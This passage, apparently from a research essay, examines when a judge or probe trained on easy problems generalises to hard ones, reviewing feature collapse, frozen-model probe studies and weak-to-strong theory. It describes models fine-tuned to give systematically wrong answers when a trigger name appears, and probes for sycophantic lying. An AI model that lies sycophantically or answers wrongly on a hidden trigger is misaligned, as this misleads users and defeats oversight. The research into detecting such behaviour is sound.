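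If a probe can read difficulty from z, the easy and hard distributions of z can't be identical. Assuming bell curves again, a probe with a rank correlation of 0.88 can sort problems into an easier and a harder half with roughly 85% accuracy, so the total variation distance between the halves is at least about 0.7. These models therefore don't learn on their own the exact matching that domain-adversarial training aims for.

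Coverage is a weaker requirement, and a probe this accurate is compatible with it. Suppose the probe's predictions fall into four bands.

| Predicted difficulty | Share of easy problems | Share of hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 5% |
| Fairly low | 30% | 15% |
| Fairly high | 15% | 30% |
| High | 5% | 50% |

A classifier that labels problems in the last two bands "hard" is right 80% of the time. But every band contains easy problems, and no band's share of the hard problems is more than ten times its share of the easy ones, so the easy problems cover the hard ones along the probe's direction.

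If the last band contained no easy problems, half of the hard problems would lie where there are no labels, and no other coordinate could restore coverage of the full vectors. This could happen when people choose the easy set by a difficulty cut-off. With such a cut-off, a probe that recovered the ratings perfectly would give the two sets no predictions in common. A probe's errors create some overlap near the cut-off, but its predictions for the hardest problems may still be higher than for any easy one. Unlike a correlation, a table like the one above would show which case holds, and making it requires no answers to hard problems.

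Coverage along the probe's direction doesn't establish coverage in the full space either, since the sets may be far apart in another direction. A lack of coverage along the probe's direction may not matter if the head's output doesn't depend on that direction, just as the good head's output didn't depend on d in the two-number example.

Language models solve many problems that are easy to identify as hard from the models' vectors. *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (2026) compared 43 of the easiest and 43 of the hardest questions in MATH-500. For each attempted solution, it measured the effective dimension of the model's vectors, which is roughly the number of directions needed to account for most of their variation. In a model with 7 billion parameters, a random hard question had a higher effective dimension than a random easy one about 96% of the time, yet the model still solved the hard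 questions in 48% of its attempts. The vectors come from the whole solution, so the difference in dimension partly reflects what the model did after reading the question.

### False overlap

Networks also do the reverse, placing unfamiliar inputs among familiar ones that have nothing relevant in common with them. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020) calls this feature collapse and reports that deep networks are prone to it unless training includes something to prevent it.

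van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, illustrate it with points in a plane. The training data are two round clouds, one for each class. An ordinary network trained to distinguish them squeezes the whole plane almost onto a line, because position along that line is all it needs to separate the clouds. A point far from both clouds in the plane can then land right on top of one of them.

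They trace the problem to the training objective of deep kernel learning, in which a network computes features and a Gaussian process makes the predictions. A Gaussian process is a statistical method that compares each new input with the training examples and becomes less certain the farther the input is from them. Once the model fits the data well, the remaining loss is mainly the logarithm of the determinant of a matrix of similarities between training examples. The determinant approaches zero as the features line up, so training can keep reducing the loss by flattening the feature space, which flattens unrelated inputs along with the training examples.

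In a test with real images, one such model classified CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles with 93.6% accuracy. The team then gave it photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its classes. The model's uncertainty distinguished these from CIFAR-10 test photographs no better than chance, scoring 0.498 where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If its features had kept the two kinds of image apart, the model should have been less certain about the house numbers. A classifier trained specifically to find the difference might still have succeeded, since the score reflects only the distances that the Gaussian process uses.

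False overlap is thus coverage without a shared label rule, like the last digit in the divisibility example. The domain-adversarial penalty merges easy and hard inputs on purpose, while feature collapse can merge them unintentionally when a network was trained only on easy ones. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) points out that both distance and density in feature space can fail as measures of unfamiliarity because of feature collapse. A hard problem's vector may be close to those of many easy problems because the same method solves them all, or because the model's representation leaves out what makes the problem hard.

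*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that as inputs move away from the training data, a network's predictions often drift towards a constant, which tends to be close to the best guess the network could make without seeing the input. Shrinking features would have this effect, because a linear head's output, w·z + b, approaches the constant b as the features z shrink towards zero.

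Inputs whose features shrink in this way would end up close together, and they would also be inside the easy hull if the easy vectors surround zero. A judge trained on easy solutions, most of them correct, might therefore drift towards accepting every hard solution. Most current language models rescale the vector to a standard size just before the head, so shrinkage in the last layer can't have quite this effect, but the features of different inputs could still become alike in earlier layers.

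Choosing the wrong vectors to compare can also make problems look more alike than they are. *Embedding Trajectory for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) describes a "pattern collapse" in which unrelated mathematical problems can have the same short number as an answer, so comparing answers shows overlap that doesn't reflect the questions. Comparing full written solutions did not fix this. The paper used a general-purpose text encoder, whose vectors represent meaning but don't accurately reflect difficulty. How well these vectors separated familiar from unfamiliar problems varied greatly across pairs of datasets.

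To prevent feature collapse, van Amersfoort and colleagues limit how much the network can change distances:

a·|x − x′| ≤ |φ(x) − φ(x′)| ≤ b·|x − x′|,

with a greater than zero. The left-hand inequality stops the network from merging inputs that are far apart, and the right-hand one stops it from tearing apart inputs that are close. Models trained with this constraint scored about 0.96 on the house-number test, though they also used a different type of network, which may account for some of the improvement. But the left-hand inequality applies to any two distant inputs, including an easy and a hard problem that the same method would solve. If the two look nothing alike as inputs, a constraint strong enough to rule out false overlap also keeps the network from creating the useful kind.

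## Whether a rule fitted to easy problems holds on hard ones

To test whether the label rule for easy problems also holds on hard ones, researchers need hard problems with reliable answers, such as college exam questions. They keep these problems out of training and use them only for scoring.

The cleanest test is to freeze the model, fit a linear probe to its representations of easy problems, and apply the probe to hard ones. Freezing the model fixes the map φ, and therefore the overlap between easy and hard representations, so training changes only the rule from z to the answer. Fine-tuning changes both the representations and the head, so either could cause a change in accuracy on hard problems.

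When a probe fitted to easy labels fails on hard problems, fitting two more probes can show why.

| Probe fitted to hard labels | Probe fitted to both sets | Why the easy probe fails on hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Fails on hard problems | Fails on hard problems | A linear head can't read the hard answers from z |
| Works on hard problems | Fails on at least one set | The two sets need different linear rules |
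| Works on hard problems | Works on both sets | One rule suits both sets, but the easy labels did not single it out |

The judge with a difficulty coordinate d and a correctness coordinate c belongs in the last row because two different heads fit the easy labels. The sign of c works on both sets, while c + 0.1(d − 0.5) accepts every hard solution. The total error of the probe fitted to both sets estimates λ for linear heads. Both extra probes require hard labels, so someone who can't label hard problems can't tell which row applies.

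### Easy examples for hard exam questions

Hase and colleagues gave language models easy questions with answers and then tested them on hard questions. Their main model, Llama-2-70B, learned from the easy questions in three ways. For prompting, they placed eight or ten solved examples just before the test question. The other two methods were a linear probe and QLoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. Each used 160 examples, because there were too few hard questions to train on more and still leave enough for testing.

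They measured success by the supervision gap recovered,

(easy − unsupervised) / (hard − unsupervised).

The three terms are accuracies on hard questions after learning from easy examples, after learning from hard examples, and with no examples. If easy examples give 57%, hard examples 58% and no examples 48%, the easy examples recover 90% of the gap between no examples and hard examples.

In most settings the figure was between 70% and 100%. The table shows the results for prompting.

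| Questions | Easy examples | Hard test questions | Gap recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | grades 3–5 | grade 8 | 96% | 86% to 106% |
| MMLU (science and mathematics) | high school | college | 97% | 38% to 156% |
| StrategyQA (trivia that combines facts) | 1–2 facts | 4–5 facts | 72% | −21% to 165% |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 2–3 steps | 6–11 steps | 79% | 19% to 139% |

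Only the ARC result is precise. The p-value for MMLU and StrategyQA is 0.079, so neither figure is clearly different from zero by the usual standard. Recovering most of the gap also doesn't guarantee high accuracy, since the model in the worked example recovers 90% of it and still gets 43% of the hard questions wrong.

Prompting doesn't change the weights, but it changes the representation of the test question, because that vector depends on the preceding examples. Of the three methods, only the linear probe keeps φ fixed, and the evidence from it is weaker. With training examples of all difficulties, the probe raised MMLU accuracy from 48.3% to 53.0%, while prompting raised it to 56.8%. The probe's smaller gain makes the ratio harder to estimate. Hase and colleagues report that recovery varied somewhat between methods, and they name only prompting and QLoRA as methods for which it stayed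 high.

When a hard label cost twice as much as an easy one, spending the budget on easy labels gave probes better accuracy on hard questions more often than not. On MMLU, easy labels were also the better choice when 10% of them and 20% of the hard labels were wrong.

Choosing among multiple-choice options is a weaker test of the label rule than accepting or rejecting a single answer. The probe scores the question together with each option and picks the option with the highest score, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change which one it picks. The head c + 0.1(d − 0.5) would pass the multiple-choice test because 0.1(d − 0.5) is the same for all solutions to one problem. It ranks a correct solution above an incorrect one, even though it would accept both if given each one alone. Real models do have something like d, since Lugoloobi and Russell could read difficulty from the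 models' vectors with a linear probe.

Hase and colleagues conjecture that easy examples elicit knowledge the model already has, in a way that doesn't depend on hardness. They suggest the examples may lead the model to rely on an internal representation of truthfulness that is the same at every level of difficulty. For the judge, this would mean that a coordinate like c exists and a few easy labels are enough to select it.

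The examples can't be teaching only the format of the answer, which would be a simpler explanation. Hase and colleagues tested this by writing trivially simple examples in the right format, and accuracy on hard questions still depended on how hard the examples were. That dependence is also evidence against complete invariance. So is the drop from 74% to 57% in the gap recovered on college questions when they replaced 8th-grade examples with 3rd-grade ones.

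### Ranking solutions to harder mathematics

An evaluator that only has to rank solutions can still be useful. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained generators to write solutions and evaluators to score them. They trained both on levels 1 to 3 of the MATH competition problems and treated levels 4 and 5 as hard.

Training the generators to imitate only easy solutions lowered their scores slightly. With the better of two training sets, a model with 34 billion parameters scored 32.2%, compared with 35.4% after training on all levels. The test set contains all five levels, though, so these scores don't measure performance on hard problems alone.

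Sun and colleagues sampled many solutions to each problem and had them vote on the answer, weighting each vote by the score from an evaluator trained only on easy problems. This did markedly better than an unweighted vote, especially on levels 4 and 5. The 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5% with a weighted vote among 1,024 samples per problem. An unweighted vote among 256 samples reached at most 46.0%, though the larger number of samples may explain part of the difference. The team also used an evaluator trained on easy problems to supply the reward in reinforcement learning. The resulting model did better than models trained on all five levels by imitation or by reward for correct final answers.

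Sun and colleagues judged the evaluators mainly by the accuracy of the final answers, not by how often they recognised a correct step. An evaluator could therefore succeed even if it scored every solution to a hard problem too high. They also fine-tuned almost all of each evaluator's weights, so φ changed during training. The experiment is good evidence that evaluators trained on easy problems help on harder ones, but it can't show whether the same label rule held for easy and hard problems in the original representations.

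### Models trained to give wrong answers

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, used probes on frozen models to judge single statements. They first fine-tuned the models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and to make a particular mistake when "Bob" appears. In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a total only if its first digit is one too high, so he accepts 47 + 86 = 233. They did this with eight models on each of twelve sets of questions, and labeled the easiest quarter of each set easy and the hardest quarter hard. They measured difficulty by the size of the smaller number for addition, and by population for questions about cities, with less populous cities counted as harder.

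In their main test, Mallen and colleagues fitted a probe to Alice's easy questions and applied it to Bob's hard ones. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Their best probe reached 0.79. A probe that had learned Bob's answers scored 0.53, and one given correct labels for Alice's questions scored 0.87. The best probe therefore recovered about 75% of the gap between those two scores.

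The results behind this average varied widely by task. The same kind of probe recovered 92% of the gap for sentiment in reviews, 81% for addition, 49% for subtraction and 40% for science questions.

The test also changes two things at once, the name and the difficulty. The best probe recovered 89% when only the name changed. When only the difficulty changed, probes trained on Alice's easy questions and tested on her hard ones did slightly worse than probes trained on all difficulties. So most probes kept working on harder questions of the same kind.

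Alice's answers to the easy questions are both correct and what the model is about to say, so a probe trained on them could learn to read either one. On Bob's questions, where the two can differ, probes on middle layers mostly tracked correctness, while some on later layers tracked the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer whose probe achieved at least 95% of the best probe's improvement over chance on questions like those it was trained on. This method needs no labels for hard questions, but it isn't guaranteed to pick a suitable layer in other models.

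Adding unlabelled hard questions made two of the methods perform worse. These methods need almost no labels, because they look for a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite scores. Each recovered 54% of the gap when fitted to Alice's easy questions, but they recovered only 15% and 36% when fitted to all the questions, including Bob's and the hard ones.

There are two reasons not to take the 75% as an estimate for problems that people can't label. Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned the models on Alice's correct answers without restricting them to easy questions, so labels on hard questions probably helped to shape φ. AUROC also doesn't depend on the threshold at which a probe accepts a solution, so a probe that accepts every incorrect solution can still have a perfect score.

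### Where transfer weakens

Later studies found more failures. Kordi and colleagues split each of six question sets into ten bands by how difficult the questions were for models. They then trained seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on one band at a time and tested them on the others.

The 14-billion-parameter model, trained on the easiest tenth of MMLU-Pro, did well on neighbouring difficulty bands but much worse on the harder half. When the gap between training and test difficulty was large enough, accuracy sometimes fell below its level before fine-tuning. On BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, training on the hardest bands made models worse at the easy ones. On ARC, training on any band changed almost nothing. On GSM8K, training transferred moderately between bands for the Qwen models but hardly at all for the Llama models.

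Kordi and colleagues updated all of each model's weights, so a change in the representation φ could be responsible when accuracy falls below its starting point. Their results show how far the benefit of fine-tuning extends, but not whether a fixed representation would have needed a different rule for harder questions.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, fitted linear probes to tell true statements from false ones in four frozen models of 2 to 9 billion parameters. The easiest statements have the form "City X is in country Y." Harder ones negate or combine such facts, or give the number of cities in a list that are in a given country. A separate series contains equations with one, two or three operations.

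In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe fitted to simple city statements worked well on negations and on pairs of facts, but poorly on counts over longer lists. A probe fitted to counts over two cities was almost perfect on such statements but reached an AUROC of 0.57 on counts over five. A probe fitted to the five-city counts reached 0.82, so the model's vectors did contain usable information about which five-city statements were true, and the two-city probe missed most of it. Without a probe fitted to both tasks, we can't tell whether the tasks need different rules or whether one rule works for both but the two-city labels weren't enough to identify it.

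The failures in arithmetic have a different cause. A probe fitted to problems with two operations scored below 0.65 on problems with three. But with one wording of the prompt, even a probe fitted to three-operation problems scored only 0.59 on them, so a linear head could hardly decode those answers.

On the counting task, probes fitted and tested on the same list length scored almost perfectly with two cities, about 0.8 with three, and only slightly lower with four or five. With two cities, the model can compare two facts without counting, so the drop at three may have more to do with the need to count than with the number of cities.

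Poulis and colleagues also found a language model in which the label rule reversed, as it did in the interval example. In layers 4 to 10, a probe that was almost perfect on plain city statements had an AUROC close to 0 on negated ones, so it ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. By the middle layers the reversal had disappeared, and the same kind of probe worked on both. So whether easy and hard statements share a rule can depend on the layer.

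These results have limits too. The harder statements are longer, so length may account for some of the failures. The probes also read a single vector at the end of the text, before the model has written any working, whereas current reasoning models solve many problems only after writing a lot of working.

### Kind of problem and difficulty

Harder problems usually differ from easy ones in kind as well as in difficulty. Poulis and colleagues report one case in which the difference in kind mattered less than the difference in difficulty. A probe fitted to one-operation equations had an average AUROC of 0.96 on statements about cities but did much worse on two-operation equations.

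*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) tested probes on different kinds of conversation. The probes read one layer of the frozen model Gemma-3-27B and had to detect high-stakes situations, replies that could harm someone, or replies that follow the user's instruction. Each task covers four to six kinds of conversation, which for high-stakes situations include medical notes, doctor-patient dialogues, and ordinary chats. The table shows how many examples a probe needed to make half of its eventual improvement on one kind, and how well a probe trained on one kind worked on the others.

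| | High-stakes | Harmful | Follows instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples needed, all of the tested kind | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| Examples needed, mixture of kinds | 8 | 18 | 117 |
| AUROC on other kinds, generated conversations | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| AUROC on other kinds, real conversations | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.59 |

The three tasks are almost equally easy to learn from examples of the kind being tested, but they differ in how much other kinds help. For high-stakes situations, medical notes are nearly as useful as chats for learning to judge chats. For instruction following, a mixture of kinds requires about ten times as many examples, because most of them help little with the kind being tested.

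"Difficulty" in the title refers to the number of examples needed, and "coverage" to whether one kind can substitute for another. Checkervarty did not vary how hard the conversations were to judge, so the study doesn't show that kind matters more than difficulty in general. Judging whether a solution is correct seems closer to judging whether a reply follows an instruction than to recognising a medical emergency. If so, the study suggests that when collecting easy labels, a few examples each of many kinds of problem would be more useful than many examples of one kind.

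Different kinds of statement can share a rule even when probes transfer poorly between them. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to five kinds of true and false statement, including empirical facts, logical inferences and facts about fictional worlds. In Llama-3.3-70B, a probe for any one kind worked on the other four. But these probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lying, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. A single probe fitted to all the kinds together still did well on every one. This is the case in the last row of the table of probes, where a shared rule exists but labels from one kind aren't enough to identify it.

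Ying and colleagues also explain that probes can look unrelated and still agree because the usual comparison, the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors, treats every coordinate alike. Suppose two probes have weights (1, 10) and (1, −10), and the second coordinate is the same for every test problem. The weight vectors point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.98, but the probes' scores differ only by a constant, so they rank the problems identically.

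Their alternative weights the comparison by how the test vectors vary,

w_A·Σw_B / √((w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B)),

where w_A and w_B are the two probes' weights and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test vectors. This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test problems. It explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Checkervarty likewise found that the directions for different kinds were nearly at right angles in all three tasks, even where one kind could replace another.

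Researchers can't use the correlation to predict whether an easy probe will work on unlabelled hard problems, because the probe w_B is fitted to labels from the test set. With those labels, they could measure the transfer directly.

In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) compare difficulty with how a model stores its knowledge. They took facts that models already know, such as which continent a place is on, and replaced each continent with a random animal. They then fine-tuned a model on some of the places and asked it about others. A model that has learned "Paris, crab" should answer "crab" for Munich if it uses the fact that both are in Europe.

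Before fine-tuning, Mehri and Schütze measured how accurately a linear probe could read the original answer, such as the continent, from the model's vector for the place. Across 70 types of fact, the probe's accuracy correlated with success on the new places at 0.87 to 0.92 in each of eleven models. The model's recall of the original facts was a weaker predictor, with a correlation of 0.63 to 0.74. When they controlled for recall, the number of answers and places, and how often the places occur in text, the correlation for probe accuracy was still 0.70 to 0.82.

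If poor recall is a rough sign that facts are hard for a model, then how the facts are represented mattered more than how hard they were. The probe also partly predicted the models' mistakes. For new places, 21.5% of wrong answers corresponded to one of the probe's top three guesses, compared with 8.8% when the team shuffled the wrong answers. However, the new places were no harder than the training places, so the result doesn't show that a rule learned from easy facts would hold for hard ones.

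### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they measure difficulty differently. Kordi and colleagues suggest that earlier work overestimated transfer by relying on human measures such as school grade. If grade is a poor predictor of which questions models get wrong, training on low grades and testing on high ones is close to an ordinary random split. But the choice of measure can't be the whole explanation, because Hase and colleagues also sorted questions by how poorly several models with about 7 billion parameters predicted the answers, and prompting still recovered most of the gap.

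Their comparisons also used different gaps in difficulty. With the model-based measure, Hase and colleagues compared the easiest 30% of questions with the hardest 30%. Kordi and colleagues could compare the easiest 10% with the hardest 10%. Both teams found that transfer declines when the gap is large enough.

The two teams also defined success differently. If a model gets 20% of hard questions right before training and 21% after training on either easy or hard ones, easy training recovers the whole supervision gap, but Kordi and colleagues would report a gain of one point. They had no results from training and testing on the same band to compare with, because each band had only one set of questions. However, training on neighbouring bands often produced larger gains than training on distant ones, which suggests that better-matched training could help and that some of the failures are real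 rather than a result of how success was defined.

The starting models also matter. Kordi and colleagues used models already trained to follow instructions. Llama-2-70B had no such training, and it solved 4.8% of GSM8K problems without examples and 56.2% after seeing eight worked solutions of mixed difficulty. Much of that improvement probably came from learning to lay out the steps and state an answer, which easy examples can teach as well as hard ones.

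Contamination is another possible explanation for good results. If a model saw the test questions and their answers during pretraining, easy examples might only prompt it to repeat what it had memorised. Hase et al. and Kordi et al. both say they can't rule this out. Contamination could also make transfer look weaker in Kordi et al.'s experiments, because a model that has memorised the answers has less room to improve. Memorisation is a less plausible explanation for Mallen et al.'s arithmetic results, since few of those sums are likely to appear in pretraining text.

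Even without the exact test questions, pretraining text contains many hard problems with answers that nobody checked for use in training. Hase and colleagues think this is why their models did better than the smaller ones in older studies, and they don't conclude that easy examples taught the models new skills. If so, pretraining shaped φ using hard problems, and the easy labels only had to select a rule. In contrastive pretraining on images, unlabelled target images similarly shaped the features before any labels were used.

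This seems the most likely explanation for the successes, but Mehri and Schütze's results suggest that a model needs more than to have seen and remembered the relevant facts. New labels extended well only where a linear probe could already read the shared structure. For problems unlike anything in the pretraining text, the model wouldn't even have seen the relevant facts. Hase and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to unsolved scientific questions, for which almost no amount of human effort produces reliable labels.

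### Evidence about overlap

Most of these experiments measured how often a model or probe was right and did not compare the positions of easy and hard vectors. The results from Hase and colleagues, Sun and colleagues, and Kordi and colleagues are therefore mainly evidence about accuracy. The frozen probes give better evidence about the label rule, but a probe can succeed without overlap, as with the sign of c, or fail despite complete coverage, as with the last digit in the divisibility example.

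Mallen and colleagues collected the outputs of probes on every layer and measured how far each question was from the usual pattern for Alice's easy questions. When they paired a random hard question of Alice's with one of Bob's, Bob's was farther away about 94% of the time. Alice's hard questions were thus relatively close to her easy ones, at least in the directions that the probes read. A probe from Alice's easy questions still recovered most of the gap on Bob's hard questions, which is consistent with transfer despite limited overlap. But the distance combines all the layers, while each successful probe used only one, and Alice's easy questions and Bob's hard ones may have been close in that layer.

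Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the variation among vectors lies along the direction that best separates true from false. It was 17% for simple statements about cities and about 1% for harder statements, which involved counts over five cities. With so small a share, a probe whose direction is slightly off could pick up enough unrelated variation to hide the difference between true and false, even if the easy vectors covered the hard ones.

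Researchers could separate the two causes by taking hard problems with known answers and grouping them by distance from the nearest easy vectors. They would have to measure distance only in the directions that matter for the answer. If an easy probe fails mainly on the distant problems, a lack of coverage is the likely cause. If it also fails on hard problems very close to easy ones that it gets right, the label rule has probably changed.

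## Mixed examples and familiar steps as a source of overlap

A rule learned from easy problems sometimes works on hard ones even without training to make their representations more similar. One possible reason is that some of the examples people can label also contain the features that matter in hard problems. Another is that a long problem can consist of steps that also occur in short ones.

### Examples with both kinds of feature

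Suppose people check solutions to mathematics problems by substituting the final number back into the problem. Some solutions are just a number, some give a number and a full argument, and some, such as proofs, give only an argument. People can reliably label any solution that includes a number, but they do little better than guessing on proofs. A model trained on these labels could learn what a valid argument looks like from the solutions that have both a number and an argument, and judge proofs better than the people who labelled its examples.

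*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) develops this idea for a pair of models. A weak model learns from correct labels and then labels new examples. A strong model learns from the weak model's labels, including the mistakes. Both models can use easy features, but only the strong model can use hard ones. Examples are easy-only, hard-only or overlapping, depending on whether they have easy features, hard features or both. The overlap density is the share of overlapping examples. The weak model has an error rate of ε₁ on examples with easy features and a much higher rate, ε₂, on hard-only examples.

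A simple calculation shows why the overlapping examples matter. Each example is a pair (e, h), where each number is 1 if that feature indicates a correct solution, −1 if it indicates an incorrect one, and 0 if the feature is missing. If there are 100 overlapping and 100 hard-only examples, and the weak model's labels are coin flips on the hard-only ones, then h agrees with the label on all 100 overlapping examples and about 50 of the others. That is 75% overall, which is a clear signal. With only 10 overlapping examples, h agrees with about 60 of 110 labels. Chance would give 55, with a standard deviation of about 5, so the strong model could easily miss the pattern. Adding more hard-only examples would only add noise, and easy-only examples contain no information about h.

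Even with many overlapping examples, the strong model need not learn h. On those examples e and h always agree, so e alone is enough to predict every reliable label. A max-margin classifier trained only on overlapping examples gives e and h equal weight and classifies every hard-only example correctly. But if the training set also contains one easy-only example of each label, the classifier puts all its weight on e, so its score for every hard-only example is 0.

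Real features are noisy, so h provides extra evidence when e is unclear, and a model can benefit from using it. In a simulation with noisy features, Shin and colleagues replaced some of the overlapping training examples with easy-only ones. Replacing a small share made little difference, but from about 30% the strong model relied too much on the easy features and did much worse.

The theory also assumes that the weak labels are right at least half the time on hard-only examples. If they are wrong on 80% of 200 hard-only examples, and there are still 100 overlapping ones, then h agrees with only 140 of the 300 labels, and a model that follows the majority would learn to reject valid arguments. People's mistakes on hard problems can be systematic in this way, so it may be safer to drop the hard-only examples than to train on guesses about them.

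### From shared features to shared supports

"Overlap" here means that one example has two kinds of feature, not that two distributions share a region. The two meanings are related. In the toy case, the reliably labelled examples are at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (1, 1) and (−1, −1), while the hard-only examples are at (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the supports share no points. But if the head uses only h, the overlapping examples and the hard-only examples are both at 1 and −1, and each value has the same label in both sets.

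Mixed examples provide coverage in the part of the representation that the head must use. Without them, every reliably labelled example has h = 0, so the easy set covers none of the hard-only examples along h. The overlap density determines how much coverage the mixed examples provide.

### The expansion condition

The proof by Shin and colleagues uses a condition called expansion, from *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024). Informally, expansion requires that examples with wrong or missing labels have many correctly labelled neighbours. Neighbours might be paraphrases of each other or inputs whose representations are close. In the example of the solutions, a solution with its final number and the same solution without it could also count as neighbours, since deleting the number turns an overlapping example into a hard-only one without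 changing whether the argument is valid.

Let B be the overlapping examples that the weak model labels correctly, and A the hard-only examples that it labels incorrectly. Expansion with constants c and q means that

P(N(U) | A) > c · P(U | B)

for every subset U that contains more than a fraction q of B, where N(U) is the set of all neighbours of examples in U. If c = 0.75 and q = 0, for instance, B as a whole has neighbours that make up more than 75% of A.

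The theorem treats each class separately, so all the examples it compares have the same true label. Suppose the strong model agrees with the weak labels throughout B and always gives neighbours the same answer. Its answers on B are correct, so its answers on their neighbours are correct too, and these include more than 75% of the hard-only examples that the weak model got wrong. In general the bound is

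err_hard ≤ d + ε₂ − 2cε₂(1 − a − b).

Here d is how often the strong model disagrees with the weak one on hard-only examples, a is how often it disagrees on B, and b is the share of B on which it treats too many neighbours differently. If ε₂ = 0.4, c = 0.75 and a = b = 0, a strong model that corrects three quarters of the weak model's mistakes and adds none has d = 0.3. The bound is then 0.3 + 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.1, which equals the error from the uncorrected quarter. If hard-only examples have no neighbours among the overlapping ones, c is 0 and the bound does not guarantee any improvement.

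Shin and colleagues also prove a version for hard examples that have no labels at all, which is closer to the case of problems that people can't judge. It requires sets of unlabelled hard examples to have many neighbours in B. If the strong model always treats neighbours alike and q is 0, its hard error is at most

(disagreement with the weak labels on overlapping examples) / (c(1 − ε₁)).

With 2% disagreement, c = 0.5 and ε₁ = 5%, that is 4.2%.

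Neither bound includes the overlap density, because both take the overlapping examples as given. A higher density could help by giving hard examples more neighbours, or by giving the strong model enough examples to learn h. Confirming expansion requires true labels, because A and B depend on which weak labels are right. Lang and colleagues tried to check the condition in experiments, which most earlier work had not done.

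### Finding and testing mixed examples

Real examples don't come with their features separated, so Shin and colleagues estimate which ones are overlapping:

1. Run the weak model and classify the examples on which it is least confident as hard-only.
2. For each remaining example, find its highest similarity to any hard-only example.
3. Classify the examples with high similarity as overlapping and the rest as easy-only.

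The method places the cut-offs where the sorted scores change abruptly. In the toy case, the overlapping example (1, 1) has an inner product of 1 with the hard-only example (0, 1), while the easy-only example (1, 0) has an inner product of 0 with it. For language models, the method uses the cosine similarity between last-layer vectors. It needs no true labels for the new examples, but its categories are guesses, because a weak model can have low confidence when an example is ambiguous, and two vectors can be similar because the texts share a topic.

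The main experiment used 19 sets of language tasks. The half-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 supplied the weak labels, and the strong model was a linear probe on the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3. The detected overlap density ranged from 13% on PAWS, a paraphrase recognition task, to 77% on Amazon product reviews. For each task, Shin and colleagues built training sets of a fixed size and varied the share of overlapping examples from 0% to 100%.

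Accuracy generally rose with the share of overlapping examples. On tasks where there were too few of these examples or the detection was too noisy, the strong model did worse than the weak one. With moderate overlap it did about as well or slightly better, and with much overlap it came close to a strong model trained on true labels. Results were similar in many cases on nine further tasks, where hand-written labelling rules replaced the weak model.

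These results fit the theory, but the removal of wrong labels may be a simpler explanation for some of the gain. The overlapping examples replaced a set that included the hard-only group, whose labels are the least reliable. A fairer comparison would replace overlapping examples with easy-only ones that have equally good labels. Shin and colleagues made that comparison only in simulations, where adding overlapping examples improved accuracy on hard-only ones but adding easy-only examples didn't. The accuracies on real tasks are also averages over whole test sets, so they don't show whether accuracy improved most on the hard-only examples.

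If the theory is right, people with a limited budget should look for problems that they can check and that require the skills hard problems need. Shin and colleagues tested an algorithm that does this by sampling from several sources and increasingly favouring those with more detected overlap. In a simulation with five sources, it found the one with an overlap density of 80%. On the real tasks, it helped in some cases but not all.

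None of this helps if hard problems share no features with the ones people can check. A research proof may depend on an idea that no checkable problem uses. The feature for that idea is then a third coordinate, which is 0 in every reliably labelled example, and the arguments in those examples don't cover it.

### Long problems made of familiar steps

A hard problem can lie far outside the set of easy problems even when every step of its solution also appears in the solutions of easy ones. In column addition, each step takes two digits and a carry, and produces one digit of the total and a new carry. Each step has only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible inputs, however long the numbers are.

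Two-digit sums contain 181 of the 200 combinations of two digits with or without an incoming carry. The units column supplies all 100 digit pairs without a carry. The tens column adds the 81 pairs of nonzero digits with a carry, because two-digit numbers don't start with zero. The missing 19 combinations have a carry and at least one zero, as in the tens column of 105 + 207. About 58% of ten-digit sums include at least one of these combinations, so a model that had only memorised the steps in two-digit sums could fail on those problems. Three-digit sums contain all 200 combinations, so a model that learned every step from them could add numbers of any length.

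The two conditions for transfer then apply to the intermediate states instead of the problems. Every state that occurs in a hard problem must also occur in easy ones, and the right next step from it must be the same. Whether this holds depends on what the model's state contains. If the state also includes the column number, a long sum reaches states such as "column seven" that never occur in two- or three-digit sums, so the first condition fails even though the arithmetic is the same. When a language model writes out its working, each new step depends on all the text so far, so its states in a long solution can differ from those in a short one even where the step is familiar.

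### Recurrent networks trained on small problems

Networks that apply the same block of layers repeatedly are well suited to testing this idea because they can take more steps on harder problems. Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (*Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, 2021) trained such recurrent networks on small problems and then ran them for more iterations on larger ones. They note that the training and test distributions are disjoint.

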